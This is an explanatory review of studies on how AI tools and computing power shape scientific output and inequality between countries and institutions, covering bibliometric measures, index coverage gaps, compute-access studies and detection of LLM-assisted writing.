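Counts by country do not show what a scientist gains by using AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. A language model trained on articles from AI journals and conferences identified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

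Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. Productive scientists at well-equipped universities may take up AI sooner, which would create a gap even if AI did not help them. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. If AI causes even part of the advantage, countries where few scientists use it lose citations and promotions as well as papers.

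Teams that used AI averaged 5.6 people, compared with 6.9 for teams that did not. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 2.0 per team instead of 2.9. Smaller teams could help a small university that struggles to assemble seven people for a project. They could also leave fewer places for beginners from poor countries who now train as junior members of foreign teams, but the study did not examine nationality.

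Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal batches of AI papers and other papers and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the centre. This distance was 4.63% smaller at the median for the AI batches, and the narrowing appeared in all six disciplines. To look for a cause, they compared topics and found that AI use was related to the amount of available data but had little to do with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority.

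The narrowing of topics extends beyond the natural sciences. In most of the 46 fields that Castro-Torres and colleagues covered, the five most common topics accounted for about 20 percentage points more of the AI-based papers than of the other papers.

Researchers are at a disadvantage when their question has little data. Someone studying heart scans can download a large collection and have results within months, while someone studying a parasite that few clinics record must first find cases and pay experts to label them, which can take many months. The first researcher will probably publish more and be cited more, and a hiring committee that counts citations will prefer that person. Students notice this and choose their topics accordingly. Questions about diseases, crops and languages in poor countries often have little data, so this affects the farmers and patients who need answers as well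 as the researchers who study them.

The measured contraction is small, though, and Hao and colleagues did not break it down by country. Some data-rich subjects are also useful to poor countries. Satellites photograph Malawi as thoroughly as Belgium, and a Malawian researcher can use the images without a field team, although checking the model on the ground would require one.

### What abstracts leave out

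Authors do not mention every method in an abstract. Castro-Torres and colleagues tested how much this matters using 347,522 articles from the open-access journal *PLOS ONE*. Their model found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts. In the social sciences and humanities, the figures were 2.4% and 11.2%.

The full-text figure is probably too high for science as a whole, because *PLOS ONE* publishes mainly empirical and quantitative work and the team did not measure how often the model wrongly detected AI use in full texts. But the country maps are based on abstracts and almost certainly understate AI use in every country.

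An equal undercount in every country would leave the rankings unchanged, but whether it is equal is unknown. If researchers in one country name their AI method in the abstract half of the time and those in another do so a quarter of the time, the first country appears to use twice as much AI when both use the same amount. These habits also change over time. Between the years up to 2019 and 2020–2024, the share of *PLOS ONE* papers with AI in the abstract rose about fourfold, from 1.1% to 4.6%, while the share with AI in the full text rose about twofold, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Part of the apparent growth in AI use is therefore due to authors becoming more likely to mention AI in abstracts.

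Studies also disagree about what counts as AI. Hao and colleagues list principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901 that condenses many variables into a few, among the most common AI methods in the papers they analyzed. Castro-Torres and colleagues classify it as an ordinary statistical method.

### Retractions

Journals retract papers found to contain serious errors or misconduct. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared retraction rates after allowing for publication type, year and language. AI-based papers had higher rates than others in every field of the social sciences and humanities, reaching 12.3 per 1,000 in education, and in every health field except veterinary science. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI-based papers, compared with 0.44 of every 1,000 others. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI-based papers had the highest rate in only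 four of 17 fields. Researchers there often develop AI methods as well as use them, which may make them better at spotting mistakes.

The finding raises the possibility that weak papers account for part of some countries' high AI prevalence. Retracted papers alone are too few to explain it, since even in education only about one AI-based paper in 80 is retracted. The retractions could reflect a larger number of poor papers that nobody has investigated, or closer scrutiny of papers about a fashionable method. The study gives no retraction rates by country, so it gives no reason to blame the belt in particular.

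### Journals that the indexes miss

OpenAlex covers far more local publishing than the commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, found 3,115 journals based in Africa in OpenAlex, 391 in Scopus and 276 in Web of Science. A study that relies on a commercial index therefore leaves out most African journals. Language restrictions exclude more papers. Our World in Data's figures cover only papers with an English title or abstract, and Hao and colleagues used only papers in English.

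But a paper listed in OpenAlex can still be missing from counts of AI use by country. Researchers need the abstract to detect AI use and the author's institution to identify the country, and many records lack one or both. For papers in African journals, OpenAlex has an abstract for 72% and an institution for 49%. OpenAlex should help most with the 584,977 papers that neither commercial index covers, but only 62% of those have an abstract and 37% an institution, compared with 93% and 82% of the papers that a commercial index also covers.

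The problem extends beyond Africa. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) attributes many differences between the two databases to missing affiliations in OpenAlex and warns that this may affect absolute counts. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) calls for better affiliation data, especially for countries and institutions that have been less visible in the past. Castro-Torres and colleagues used a collection of more than 143 million works from 2002 to 2022, but their maps contain only 77.5 million from a slightly longer period, most likely because of missing affiliations.

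These gaps affect prevalence more than adoption rates. Suppose that the 1,000 papers counted for country X are only a third of what its researchers publish, and that the other 2,000 are in local journals where 2% of papers use AI. X would then have 140 AI-based papers out of 3,000. Its adoption rate would rise only from 0.1 to 0.14 per 100,000 inhabitants, leaving it about as far behind Y as before, while its prevalence would fall from 10% to 4.7%, slightly below Y's. The low adoption rates in sub-Saharan Africa are therefore fairly reliable, but the high prevalence in the belt could partly come from an index that covers a country's international, technical papers and misses its local ones.

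### Records that end in 2024

The maps by Castro-Torres and colleagues stop at the end of 2024, and the life science data at the end of 2022. Most of the AI they record is of an older kind than foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) estimates that in 2024 only 1.1% of scientific publications used unmodified foundation models, and another 0.3% used customised versions.

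A team has to train a bean-leaf classifier, but a language model can sort documents or extract figures from them after a few lines of instruction, so the spread of language models since 2024 could have changed which countries use AI for research. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found larger increases in AI-assisted writing where English proficiency is lower. Studies measure prevalence as a share of all papers, so if AI-assisted writing leads to more papers of every kind, the prevalence of AI in a country's research could fall while its number of AI-based papers rises.

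### Whether the gap is growing

A direct answer would need yearly counts of AI-based papers per inhabitant, separately for rich and poor countries. The maps by Castro-Torres and colleagues combine 23 years into one total per country, so they can't show a trend. Other studies come closer, but they also count papers about AI itself.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* reports that inequality between countries in AI papers has risen sharply over the past decade, while overall research output has not become more concentrated.

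*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) helps show which countries are pulling ahead in AI publishing. It uses OpenAlex papers classified under AI or machine learning and splits credit for joint papers among their authors. It covers the European Union and 11 countries, three of them EU members. An index of concentration among them was lowest in 2016 and highest in 2024 and 2025. The table groups Hung's figures and adds a last row for all other countries, calculated by subtraction.

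| Share of the world's AI publications | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and European Union | 57% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | 23% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| China | 5% | 29% | 21% | 36% |
| India | 1% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| All other countries | 14% | 16% | 22% | 18% |

China's rise explains most of the recent concentration. The old leaders lost more than half their share, so the figures do not show the countries that started with the most resources moving further ahead. China was a lower-middle-income country in 2000, but it had the money and the universities to expand on a scale few others could match.

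The last row is the most relevant to the question. The other countries' share grew from 14% to 22% in the two decades to 2020 and then fell to 18%. The group includes Australia and Switzerland as well as Brazil, Iran, Indonesia and all of Africa, so the poorest countries may have done better or worse than the group as a whole. If the world's output of AI papers doubled between 2020 and 2025, these countries would have published about 65% more papers even though their share fell.

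Hung warns that the 2025 figures are provisional and that OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications. If the publications without affiliations come disproportionately from poorer countries, as the African records suggest, the figures in the last two rows are too low.

India is the clearest example of a poorer country gaining ground. Its share of AI publications was almost nine times as large in 2025 as in 2000. But within Hung's group of 12, India had about 13% of all AI papers in 2025 and only 8% of those in the top quarter by citations. China had 38% of the papers and 48% of the highly cited ones.

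## Studies that link computing power to research results

Publication counts show which countries produce AI-based research, but not whether computing power explains the differences. Most studies of that link compare papers that used a lot of computing with papers that used little. More skilled researchers may also have had more access to computing, so these comparisons could overstate its effect. A few studies avoid part of this problem by examining a sudden change in the importance of computing, or a rule that gave some researchers less computing time than others for reasons unrelated to their work.

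### Papers that combine AI with a supercomputer

Stefano Bianchini, Aldo Geuna and Fazliddin Shermatov first posted *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* in November 2025 and have since revised it. They searched the Scopus index for 203 AI-related terms and found more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024. The list includes broad terms such as "image processing" and "virtual reality", and only 44% of the papers match a stricter list of 20 terms.

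Researchers usually thank a supercomputing centre in their acknowledgments, so the team searched that section for words such as "supercomputer". They found about 228,000 papers that had used high-performance computing (HPC), and 25,160 of these also matched an AI term. To see how many HPC papers the search missed, they had a language model read the full text of some papers by registered users of computing centres in Strasbourg and Turin. The search had caught 70% of the HPC papers in Strasbourg and 62% in Turin, with no false positives.

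The definition of HPC leaves out cloud rental and a laboratory's own machines, however powerful, so a paper in the "AI only" group may have used more computing than one in the "AI and HPC" group. The comparison is therefore between researchers with and without access to a large shared machine.

Bianchini and colleagues call a paper novel if it introduces a word that at least five later papers use within five years. After adjusting for team size, the authors' earlier citations, the rank of the journal and institution, country, field and year, they estimated that a paper using neither AI nor high-performance computing (HPC) had about a 5% chance of being novel. The chance was 7% to 8% with one of the two and 16% with both. Adding the separate gains from AI and HPC to the 5% would give only 9% to 11%, so using both is associated with a larger gain in novelty than the two separate gains combined.

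These percentages apply only to papers from 2017 to 2024 that were among the most cited 1% in their field and year. The study started with 281,617 such papers, of which about 3,100 acknowledged HPC and a smaller number also used AI. The estimates therefore describe differences among highly cited papers and can't be applied directly to an ordinary paper from an ordinary university.

Papers that used both tools also reached the top 1% more often. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of them did, five times the rate expected by chance. In most other fields the rate was above 2%. The team acknowledges that stronger researchers may simply have taken up these tools first. Committees often award supercomputer time on merit, so users would probably do better even if the machine added nothing.

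The team also ran the novelty estimate separately by region. The extra gain from combining AI with HPC was clear in the United States and somewhat less certain in the European Union. In China it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the rest of the world it was about twice the American figure, but too uncertain to rule out zero. That last group includes Canada and Japan as well as the poorest countries, so the study cannot show whether researchers in poor countries would benefit from a supercomputer as much as American researchers do.

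About 1% of AI papers acknowledge using high-performance computing (HPC). If the search misses 30% to 38% of HPC papers, as it did for Strasbourg and Turin, the true figure is about 1.5%. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that much AI research runs on less powerful machines. A shortage of supercomputers could therefore affect a country's share of the most novel and most cited papers, but it can explain little of the gap between countries in the total number of AI papers.

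### Measuring concentration between countries

The team used the Top500 list to measure how unevenly supercomputers are spread over 56 countries. In 2023, four countries had 74% of the listed machines and of their combined speed. To follow inequality over time, the team calculated the mean log deviation:

mean log deviation = (1/N) × sum of ln(mean / holding)

N is the number of countries and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is calculated by dividing the average holding by each country's own holding, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios. A country with the average holding contributes zero and a country far below it contributes a large number, so the index is very sensitive to the countries with the smallest holdings.

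Suppose four countries have 40 units of computing power between them. If each has 10, every logarithm is ln(10/10) = 0, so the index is 0. If one has 37 and the others have 1 each, the logarithm is ln(10/37) = −1.31 for the country with 37 and ln(10/1) = 2.30 for each of the others. The index is the average across the four countries, about 1.40.

| Holdings of the four countries | Mean log deviation |
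|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| 37, 1, 1, 1 | 1.40 |
| 39.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.11 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | No value, or 0 if one leaves out the countries with nothing |

In the last row the formula requires dividing by zero, so the index has no value. Excluding the three countries with nothing leaves one country, which holds exactly the average, so the index falls to 0, the value for perfect equality. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on which number one picks.

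The panel covers only the 56 countries that have had a machine on the Top500 list, so the index measures inequality among those countries and leaves out the gap between them and the other 140 or so, which include most of the poorest.

Leaving out zeros can also make the index move the wrong way. If two countries have 20 units each and nobody else has any, the index is 0. If a third country then installs a machine worth 1 unit, the index jumps to 0.62, although computing power is now spread slightly more equally. The number of countries on the list rose sharply until the mid-2010s, so newcomers with small machines may account for part of any rise in the index over those years. The share held by the top four countries doesn't have this weakness, because adding countries with nothing leaves it at 74%.

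The problem probably has less effect on the team's finding that inequality in AI papers is growing, because almost all countries with universities publish some AI papers.

Bianchini and colleagues also found that countries with more supercomputing capacity produced more breakthrough papers, defined as both highly cited and novel. This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because the comparison uses national totals and large countries tend to have more of both. It covers only countries with some capacity, at least 25 papers combining AI and HPC, and at least one breakthrough. It also counts only breakthroughs that acknowledge HPC, so a country without supercomputers could hardly score well, however good its other research was.

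### GPU capacity and citations

Supercomputer use is a yes-or-no measure, but many papers on language processing state which GPUs the team used and how many. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used a language model to extract this information from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 5,360 papers gave both the GPU model and the number. To measure computing power, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the top speed of each chip, using the largest set-up that a paper reported.

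In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported capacity. They received 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of other papers. However, most of the papers in that top 10% came from outside the high-capacity group.

Chen and colleagues found that a paper with ten times the GPU capacity ranked 3.5 percentiles higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. This estimate adjusts for topic, year, conference and team size. At that rate, 100 times the capacity would correspond to a rise of about seven places in a ranking of 100. Capacity explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank. When papers were ranked against a broader field, the difference for ten times the capacity fell to 1.3 percentiles, and the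 true difference could be zero.

The production function from economic theory predicts a weak link of about this size. If the top fifth of papers has 87% of the computing capacity, it has about 27 times as much per paper as the rest. With the exponents of 0.145 to 0.176 from computer vision, those papers should each produce 1.6 to 1.8 times as many new ideas. If citations were proportional to new ideas, the group would get 29% to 31% of them, almost exactly its actual share. Citations are a rough stand-in for ideas, so the match may be partly luck. Computing can still be useful even if the link is weak.

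Two features of the study probably make the link between computing power and research results look weaker than it is. It covers only papers accepted by leading conferences, so it misses teams that could not afford the experiments needed to get a paper accepted. Authors also often report their GPU use inaccurately. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 researchers about 312 papers. Among the 140 papers with both a published GPU count and a figure from the author, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Some of the unreported GPUs had run experiments that were left out of the final paper.

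Hao and colleagues also examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Citations were only modestly linked to the number of GPUs and more strongly linked to their combined speed. The papers typically used four GPUs. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days. Running four GPUs continuously for that long would take about 11,800 GPU hours, or about $24,000 at $2 an hour. Few projects use their GPUs continuously, so the actual cost would usually be lower.

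GPU use depended more on the kind of project than on the conference. Papers that trained a model from scratch used significantly more GPUs than papers that adapted or ran an existing one, but made up only 13% of the total. The most common models in the papers were Meta's open-weight Llama models.

The same team found no consistent link between a country's income per head and its number of funded papers on foundation models. The United States and China had the most, despite their very different incomes per head. But only 15% of the papers named the country and agency that funded them, and the comparison used totals, which favour large countries.

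A growing number of teams also query a company's model over the internet and use no GPUs of their own. Chen and colleagues point out that such work can depend on a great deal of computing that no paper reports. These teams are limited by the company's prices and terms of access.

### Before and after GPUs

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, a contest for programs that recognise what is in photographs. The result surprised the organisers, and AI researchers quickly turned to GPUs. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses this shift to study what happens to universities when a field suddenly needs expensive equipment.

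"The De-democratization of AI" (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, where GPUs became important after 2012. The other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering, which deep learning had affected much less. Ahmed and Wahed used a method called synthetic control to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. For each AI conference, they built a comparison from the 47 other conferences, weighted to match its development before 2012.

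The table gives the difference between the actual and estimated numbers for each conference and year. The first column counts a paper once for every group with an author on it, and the second divides the credit among the authors.

| Group | Papers with any author from the group | Papers with credit divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
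| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The second column is less favourable to universities outside the top 50 because it gives them less credit for papers they wrote with companies or elite universities. Companies mostly chose elite partners, and their joint papers with the top 50 universities rose about six times as much as those with universities ranked 301 to 500.

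Ahmed and Wahed calculate that the universities ranked 301 to 500 published about 25% fewer papers than they would have without deep learning. They calculated this percentage by dividing the loss by the group's average across all 57 conferences. AI conferences are larger than most, so the percentage loss at those conferences was probably smaller.

The design rules out several other explanations. If rich universities and companies had been pulling ahead in computer science generally, they would have done so at the other 47 conferences too. When the researchers pretended the change had happened in 2009, or applied the method to software engineering conferences, they found no effect on technology firms. Using university rankings from 2011 gave similar results, so success in AI after 2012 did not affect which universities counted as elite.

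The design cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of data and skilled staff, because deep learning made all three more valuable at once. The researchers offer some further evidence that computing mattered. In abstracts from one large AI conference, companies and top universities mentioned GPUs and neural networks more often, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. Companies also gained most in the years when the largest models used the most computing. But pay for AI researchers, company datasets and much else also grew over those years, so the same pattern would appear even if computing were not the main cause.

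Ahmed and Wahed cite an earlier study which found that Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, helped researchers at middle-ranked universities more than those at elite ones. Bitnet made it cheaper to work with people elsewhere, whereas deep learning raised the cost of taking part. Free models could have an effect more like Bitnet's, but their data end in 2019, before researchers had many such models.

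The study compares institutions rather than countries. Its ranking covers universities worldwide, but few if any of the top 500 are in low-income countries, so the poorest countries are almost absent from the results. The losses among universities ranked 201 to 500 suggest what may happen to institutions with fewer resources. If a university had no presence at these conferences in 2011, any harm to it would appear as a failure to gain one rather than as a loss.

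### Universities and companies

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. University laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone produced 81%.

At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with an author from a company reported hardware that was, on average, about five times as powerful as other teams'. The two groups overlapped a lot. Some company teams had no more computing power than academic teams, but about 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic teams.

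To test whether computing was linked to the decline, the team compared 25 areas of machine learning, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. They counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts as a sign of heavy computing. Where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7% overall and by 2.4% in natural language processing.

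Comparing areas within one field rules out a general cause, such as low pay, that would have set universities back evenly in every area. Two other explanations remain. Companies may have moved into language and vision, which need a lot of computing, because those areas make money. Universities may also have written more papers jointly with companies, which would lower the share written only by academics without reducing the number of academics. Joint teams have produced about a fifth of large models since 2012.

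The team found that institutions had made up for a lack of computing power in two ways. Chinese research organisations, some with generous government support, produced a notable share of the large models built outside industry. This suggests that public money can close part of the gap, at least in a country with China's resources. Academics also used models that companies had released. BERT, a language model that Google made freely available in 2018, featured in 20 NeurIPS papers in 2019 and 65 in 2021. Universities that could not train large models thus continued to publish research on them, using models that companies had designed.

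### Researchers who got less computing time than they needed

Comparing universities with and without supercomputers is a more direct test than tracking changes across a whole field. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports a Clemson University study that compared American universities that had a machine on the Top500 list with those that did not. Universities with a listed machine were twice as efficient at producing research in chemistry and 35% more efficient in civil engineering, with smaller advantages in physics and evolutionary biology. The researchers found no advantage in computer science, economics or English, and mixed results in biology.

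Universities with supercomputers were ahead in some fields but not in English or economics, which makes it less likely that they were simply better universities. But a university that was already strong in chemistry may have bought a supercomputer because its chemists asked for one. The finding of no gain in computer science dates from before most AI researchers needed large machines, and may no longer hold.

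Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied a setting in which the amount of computing time researchers received depended partly on luck. XSEDE was a network of supercomputers, funded by the US National Science Foundation until 2022, that researchers at American organisations could use for free. Applicants requested an amount of time, and a committee of experts recommended how much each project needed, without knowing how much was available or what others had requested. Demand always exceeded supply, so a formula cut the recommendations to fit. The size of the cut depended on how busy the machines were that quarter, how much time the committee had recommended, and how much of the project's funding came from the foundation.

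Two researchers with projects of equal size and quality could therefore receive different shares of the computing time they needed because one applied in a busier quarter. The study compares such researchers, adjusting for the recommendation, funding, field and year. This avoids the main weakness of the other studies, which is that better researchers get more computing. The size of the cut was also unrelated to a researcher's seniority, institution or earlier publications.

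The sample covers 711 grants from 2015 to 2022. On average, researchers received 90% of the recommended computing time, though one in ten received 59% or less. Each additional ten percentage points led to about 15% more papers, and receiving the full amount instead of 59% led to about 60% more.

This effect is much stronger than the theory suggested. For a researcher at 90%, ten more percentage points is about 11% more computing, so the number of papers rises at least in proportion. In the computer-vision estimates, 11% more computing would produce only about 2% more new ideas. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. It is easier to produce more papers than more ideas, and the total includes only papers linked to XSEDE, so it misses work that researchers with too little computing time did on other machines.

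The rest probably comes from complementarity between computing time and other research inputs. XSEDE applicants had already chosen a question, hired staff and tested their programs on a small trial allowance. Computing time was the one thing missing, so a shortage of it set their research back a lot.

Extra computing time also changed what people studied. Boudou and McKeon used a database that lists the main concepts in each paper. When researchers received ten percentage points more of their recommended time, they chose concepts that other XSEDE users had studied about 5% less and covered about 5% more concepts in each paper. Their average citations did not rise, and their least-cited papers received fewer citations.

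This helps explain why citation studies find so little benefit from computing power. If more computing leads to more papers on less popular subjects, with about the same number of citations each, a study of citations per paper alone will miss most of the benefit. The pattern also suggests that researchers who are short of computing may publish less and keep to narrower, more familiar subjects.

The results do not cover people without any access, since every researcher in the sample received some computing time. They also leave out about 230 grants for which no related paper was found. If some of those projects failed for lack of computing, the true effect is larger, although grants with deeper cuts were no more likely to be left out.

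The experiment also concerns computing in general rather than AI. The most common fields in the sample were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering, which have long used supercomputers for simulations. A simulation that needs 1,000 hours often has no substitute that needs less computing time, while someone sorting speeches by topic can switch to a smaller model and lose little. A computing shortage is therefore likely to have a smaller effect on AI-based projects that can use an existing model, and an effect closer to the XSEDE result on those that must train a large one.

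Only researchers based in the United States could apply to XSEDE, so the study compares researchers within one of the best-equipped research systems in the world. A similar test in a poorer country would need a shared national computer that received more requests for time than it could meet, and records of how its managers allocated the time.

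## Studies of AI writing and research assistants

Researchers can use a chatbot without a supercomputer, a large dataset or an engineer, so AI assistants may help those who lack computing power. If AI replaces scarce expertise, as some theory predicts, researchers with the fewest specialists around them should gain most. Most of the evidence is about English-language editing, because rewritten text leaves countable traces, while help with code or ideas usually leaves none. This evidence is the strongest so far that AI may narrow the gap between countries.

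### Detecting AI-assisted writing

Chatbots use some words more often than scientists do. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific papers. Researchers use such changes to estimate how many authors had help from chatbots.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, followed 379 of these marker words through 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They extended each word's trend from 2018–2022 to see how common it would have been without chatbots. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. At least 17% of abstracts therefore contained it because of AI. The true share of AI-assisted abstracts must be higher, because chatbots also edited some that would have contained "these" anyway. The team corrects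 for this with a formula:

share of papers with AI help ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For "these", the result is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Counting papers that contain any word from a long list brings the estimate close to the true share, because nearly every AI-edited text uses at least one of those words. When the team tested the method on simulated papers with a known share, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

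By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. The figure for all of 2024 was 52%, whereas earlier studies had put it at 12% to 16%. Those studies used the difference between observed and expected frequencies, which always underestimates the share.

Another method estimates how much of the text is AI-generated. Researchers have a chatbot rewrite or produce scientific text, compare its wording with that of papers from before 2023, and find the mixture of the two that best matches recent papers. The estimate depends on which chatbot they use and what instructions they give it. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one that found AI help in 35% of abstracts and another that found it in 18%.

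The two methods can give very different figures for the same papers. If every author had a chatbot rewrite a fifth of the sentences, the first would give about 100% and the second about 20%.

Neither method is much use for judging a single paper. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them. Their classifier did better than two commercial detectors, which missed many of the polished abstracts, but it also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed as AI-polished.

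Estimates for the most recent years are based on a trend that ended in 2022. Some scientists may have picked up the chatbots' vocabulary in their own writing, and others now avoid it. Comparisons between countries are also weakened because a small error in the share of papers expected to contain the listed words without AI changes some countries' estimates much more than others'. In 2025, 95% of British papers in the sample of Holzwarth and colleagues contained at least one word from the list they used for countries, and about 93% would have done so without AI. Those figures give an estimate of 29%, but if the expected share were 94% instead of 93%, the estimate would be 17%. Chinese papers started from a much lower level, so the same one-point change would move China's estimate of 82% by only about one point.

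### Who uses AI to write

Liu and colleagues applied the second method to the introductions and discussions of more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries.

These figures amount to fivefold and threefold rises, but that comparison exaggerates the difference. Few scientists had a usable AI writing tool in 2021, so the starting figures are probably mostly false alarms, and growth rates calculated from them are unreliable. The increases were 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points. After adjusting for journal, subfield, number of authors and length, the team found that papers from non-English-speaking countries had gained only two points more.

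Differences between individual countries were larger and roughly tracked English proficiency. The average share rose by 10.2 points in China and 3.5 points in the Netherlands.

The increase was also larger for corresponding authors (usually a paper's senior researchers) who had published less, had fewer citations or had started their careers within the past 15 years. Papers from universities outside the world's top 100 in life sciences and medicine gained more than papers from those inside it. First authors usually write the draft, and among those in non-English-speaking countries, experience made little difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because they all face the language barrier directly.

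One result, however, suggests that AI assistants could widen the gap between countries. Scientists who had already published AI research increased their use of these assistants more than other scientists did, particularly in non-English-speaking countries. People with technical experience, who are scarce in poor countries, therefore seem quicker to adopt even a tool that needs no programming.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share of full papers with signs of AI help in 2025 for the 20 countries with the most papers in their collection. The table shows nine of these countries.

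| Country of first author | Papers with signs of AI help, 2025 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% |
| China | 82% |
| Iran | 78% |
| India | 69% |
| Turkey | 67% |
| Brazil | 63% |
| Japan | 55% |
| United States | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 28% |

For all countries where most people are native English speakers, the figure was 37%, compared with 72% for the rest of the world.

However, the non-English-speaking countries include Japan, Germany and South Korea, which have plenty of money for research, while Nigeria, Ghana and Malawi use English in their universities. No low-income country is among the 20. A tool that helps a professor in Seoul catch up with one in Chicago may do nothing to narrow the gap between either of them and a lecturer in Lilongwe.

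In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 69,209 papers on health informatics, the use of computing in medicine. AI-assisted papers were more likely than others to have a first author in a country where English is not the main language, but only modestly more likely to have a last author in a low- or middle-income country. This is consistent with chatbots lowering the language barrier more than other barriers, though the sample covers a single field.

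### Whether users publish more

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They treated an author's first abstract that looked AI-assisted as the start of AI use, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using it. AI users posted 36% more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in biology, and 60% more in the social sciences, law and humanities.

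Some of the additional preprints may never have reached a journal. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) counted only peer-reviewed articles, by 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. It classed researchers as AI users if marker words became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022, and matched them with researchers who had similar earlier records. Users published about 19% more than the comparison group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Under other definitions of a user, the 2025 figure ranged from 52% to 88%.

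In both studies, the gain was larger for researchers who were likely to find English harder. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred this difficulty from names and institutions, and Filimonovic and colleagues inferred it from how much a country's languages differ from English.

| Papers counted | Increase among users likely to find English harder | Increase among users in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|
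| Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 43% | 24% |
| Preprints in the social sciences, law and humanities | 89% | 46% |
| Peer-reviewed social science articles, 2025 | 97% | 57% |

In the preprint rows, the first column of figures covers people with Asian names at Asian institutions, and the second covers people with Caucasian names. Names are only a rough indicator of a person's first language.

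In the three rows, the first group's output grew 16% to 29% more than the second group's. At 29%, a twofold gap in output between two researchers would fall to about 1.6-fold. A 50-fold gap between two countries in papers per inhabitant would fall to about 39-fold, an improvement that would leave most of the gap in place. The difference in the number of papers between the two countries could still grow.

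Liu and colleagues found a weaker link between AI use and output. They compared how much biomedical scientists published in the two years before and the two years after ChatGPT appeared, including only those who published in both periods. Each additional ten-percentage-point rise in a scientist's share of AI-generated text was associated with an additional increase of about a quarter to a third of a paper. The gap in output between English- and non-English-speaking countries was widest among scientists whose AI use had hardly changed and narrower among heavier users.

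The larger estimates probably overstate the tools' effect. People who post many papers are more likely to have one that looks AI-assisted, and scientists who are about to have a productive year may be more eager to try a new tool. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not present their result as causal. When teams get larger, papers per author also grow faster than the total number of papers, because every co-author gets credit for the same article. Users in the social science study had about 17% more co-authors in 2025 than the comparison group.

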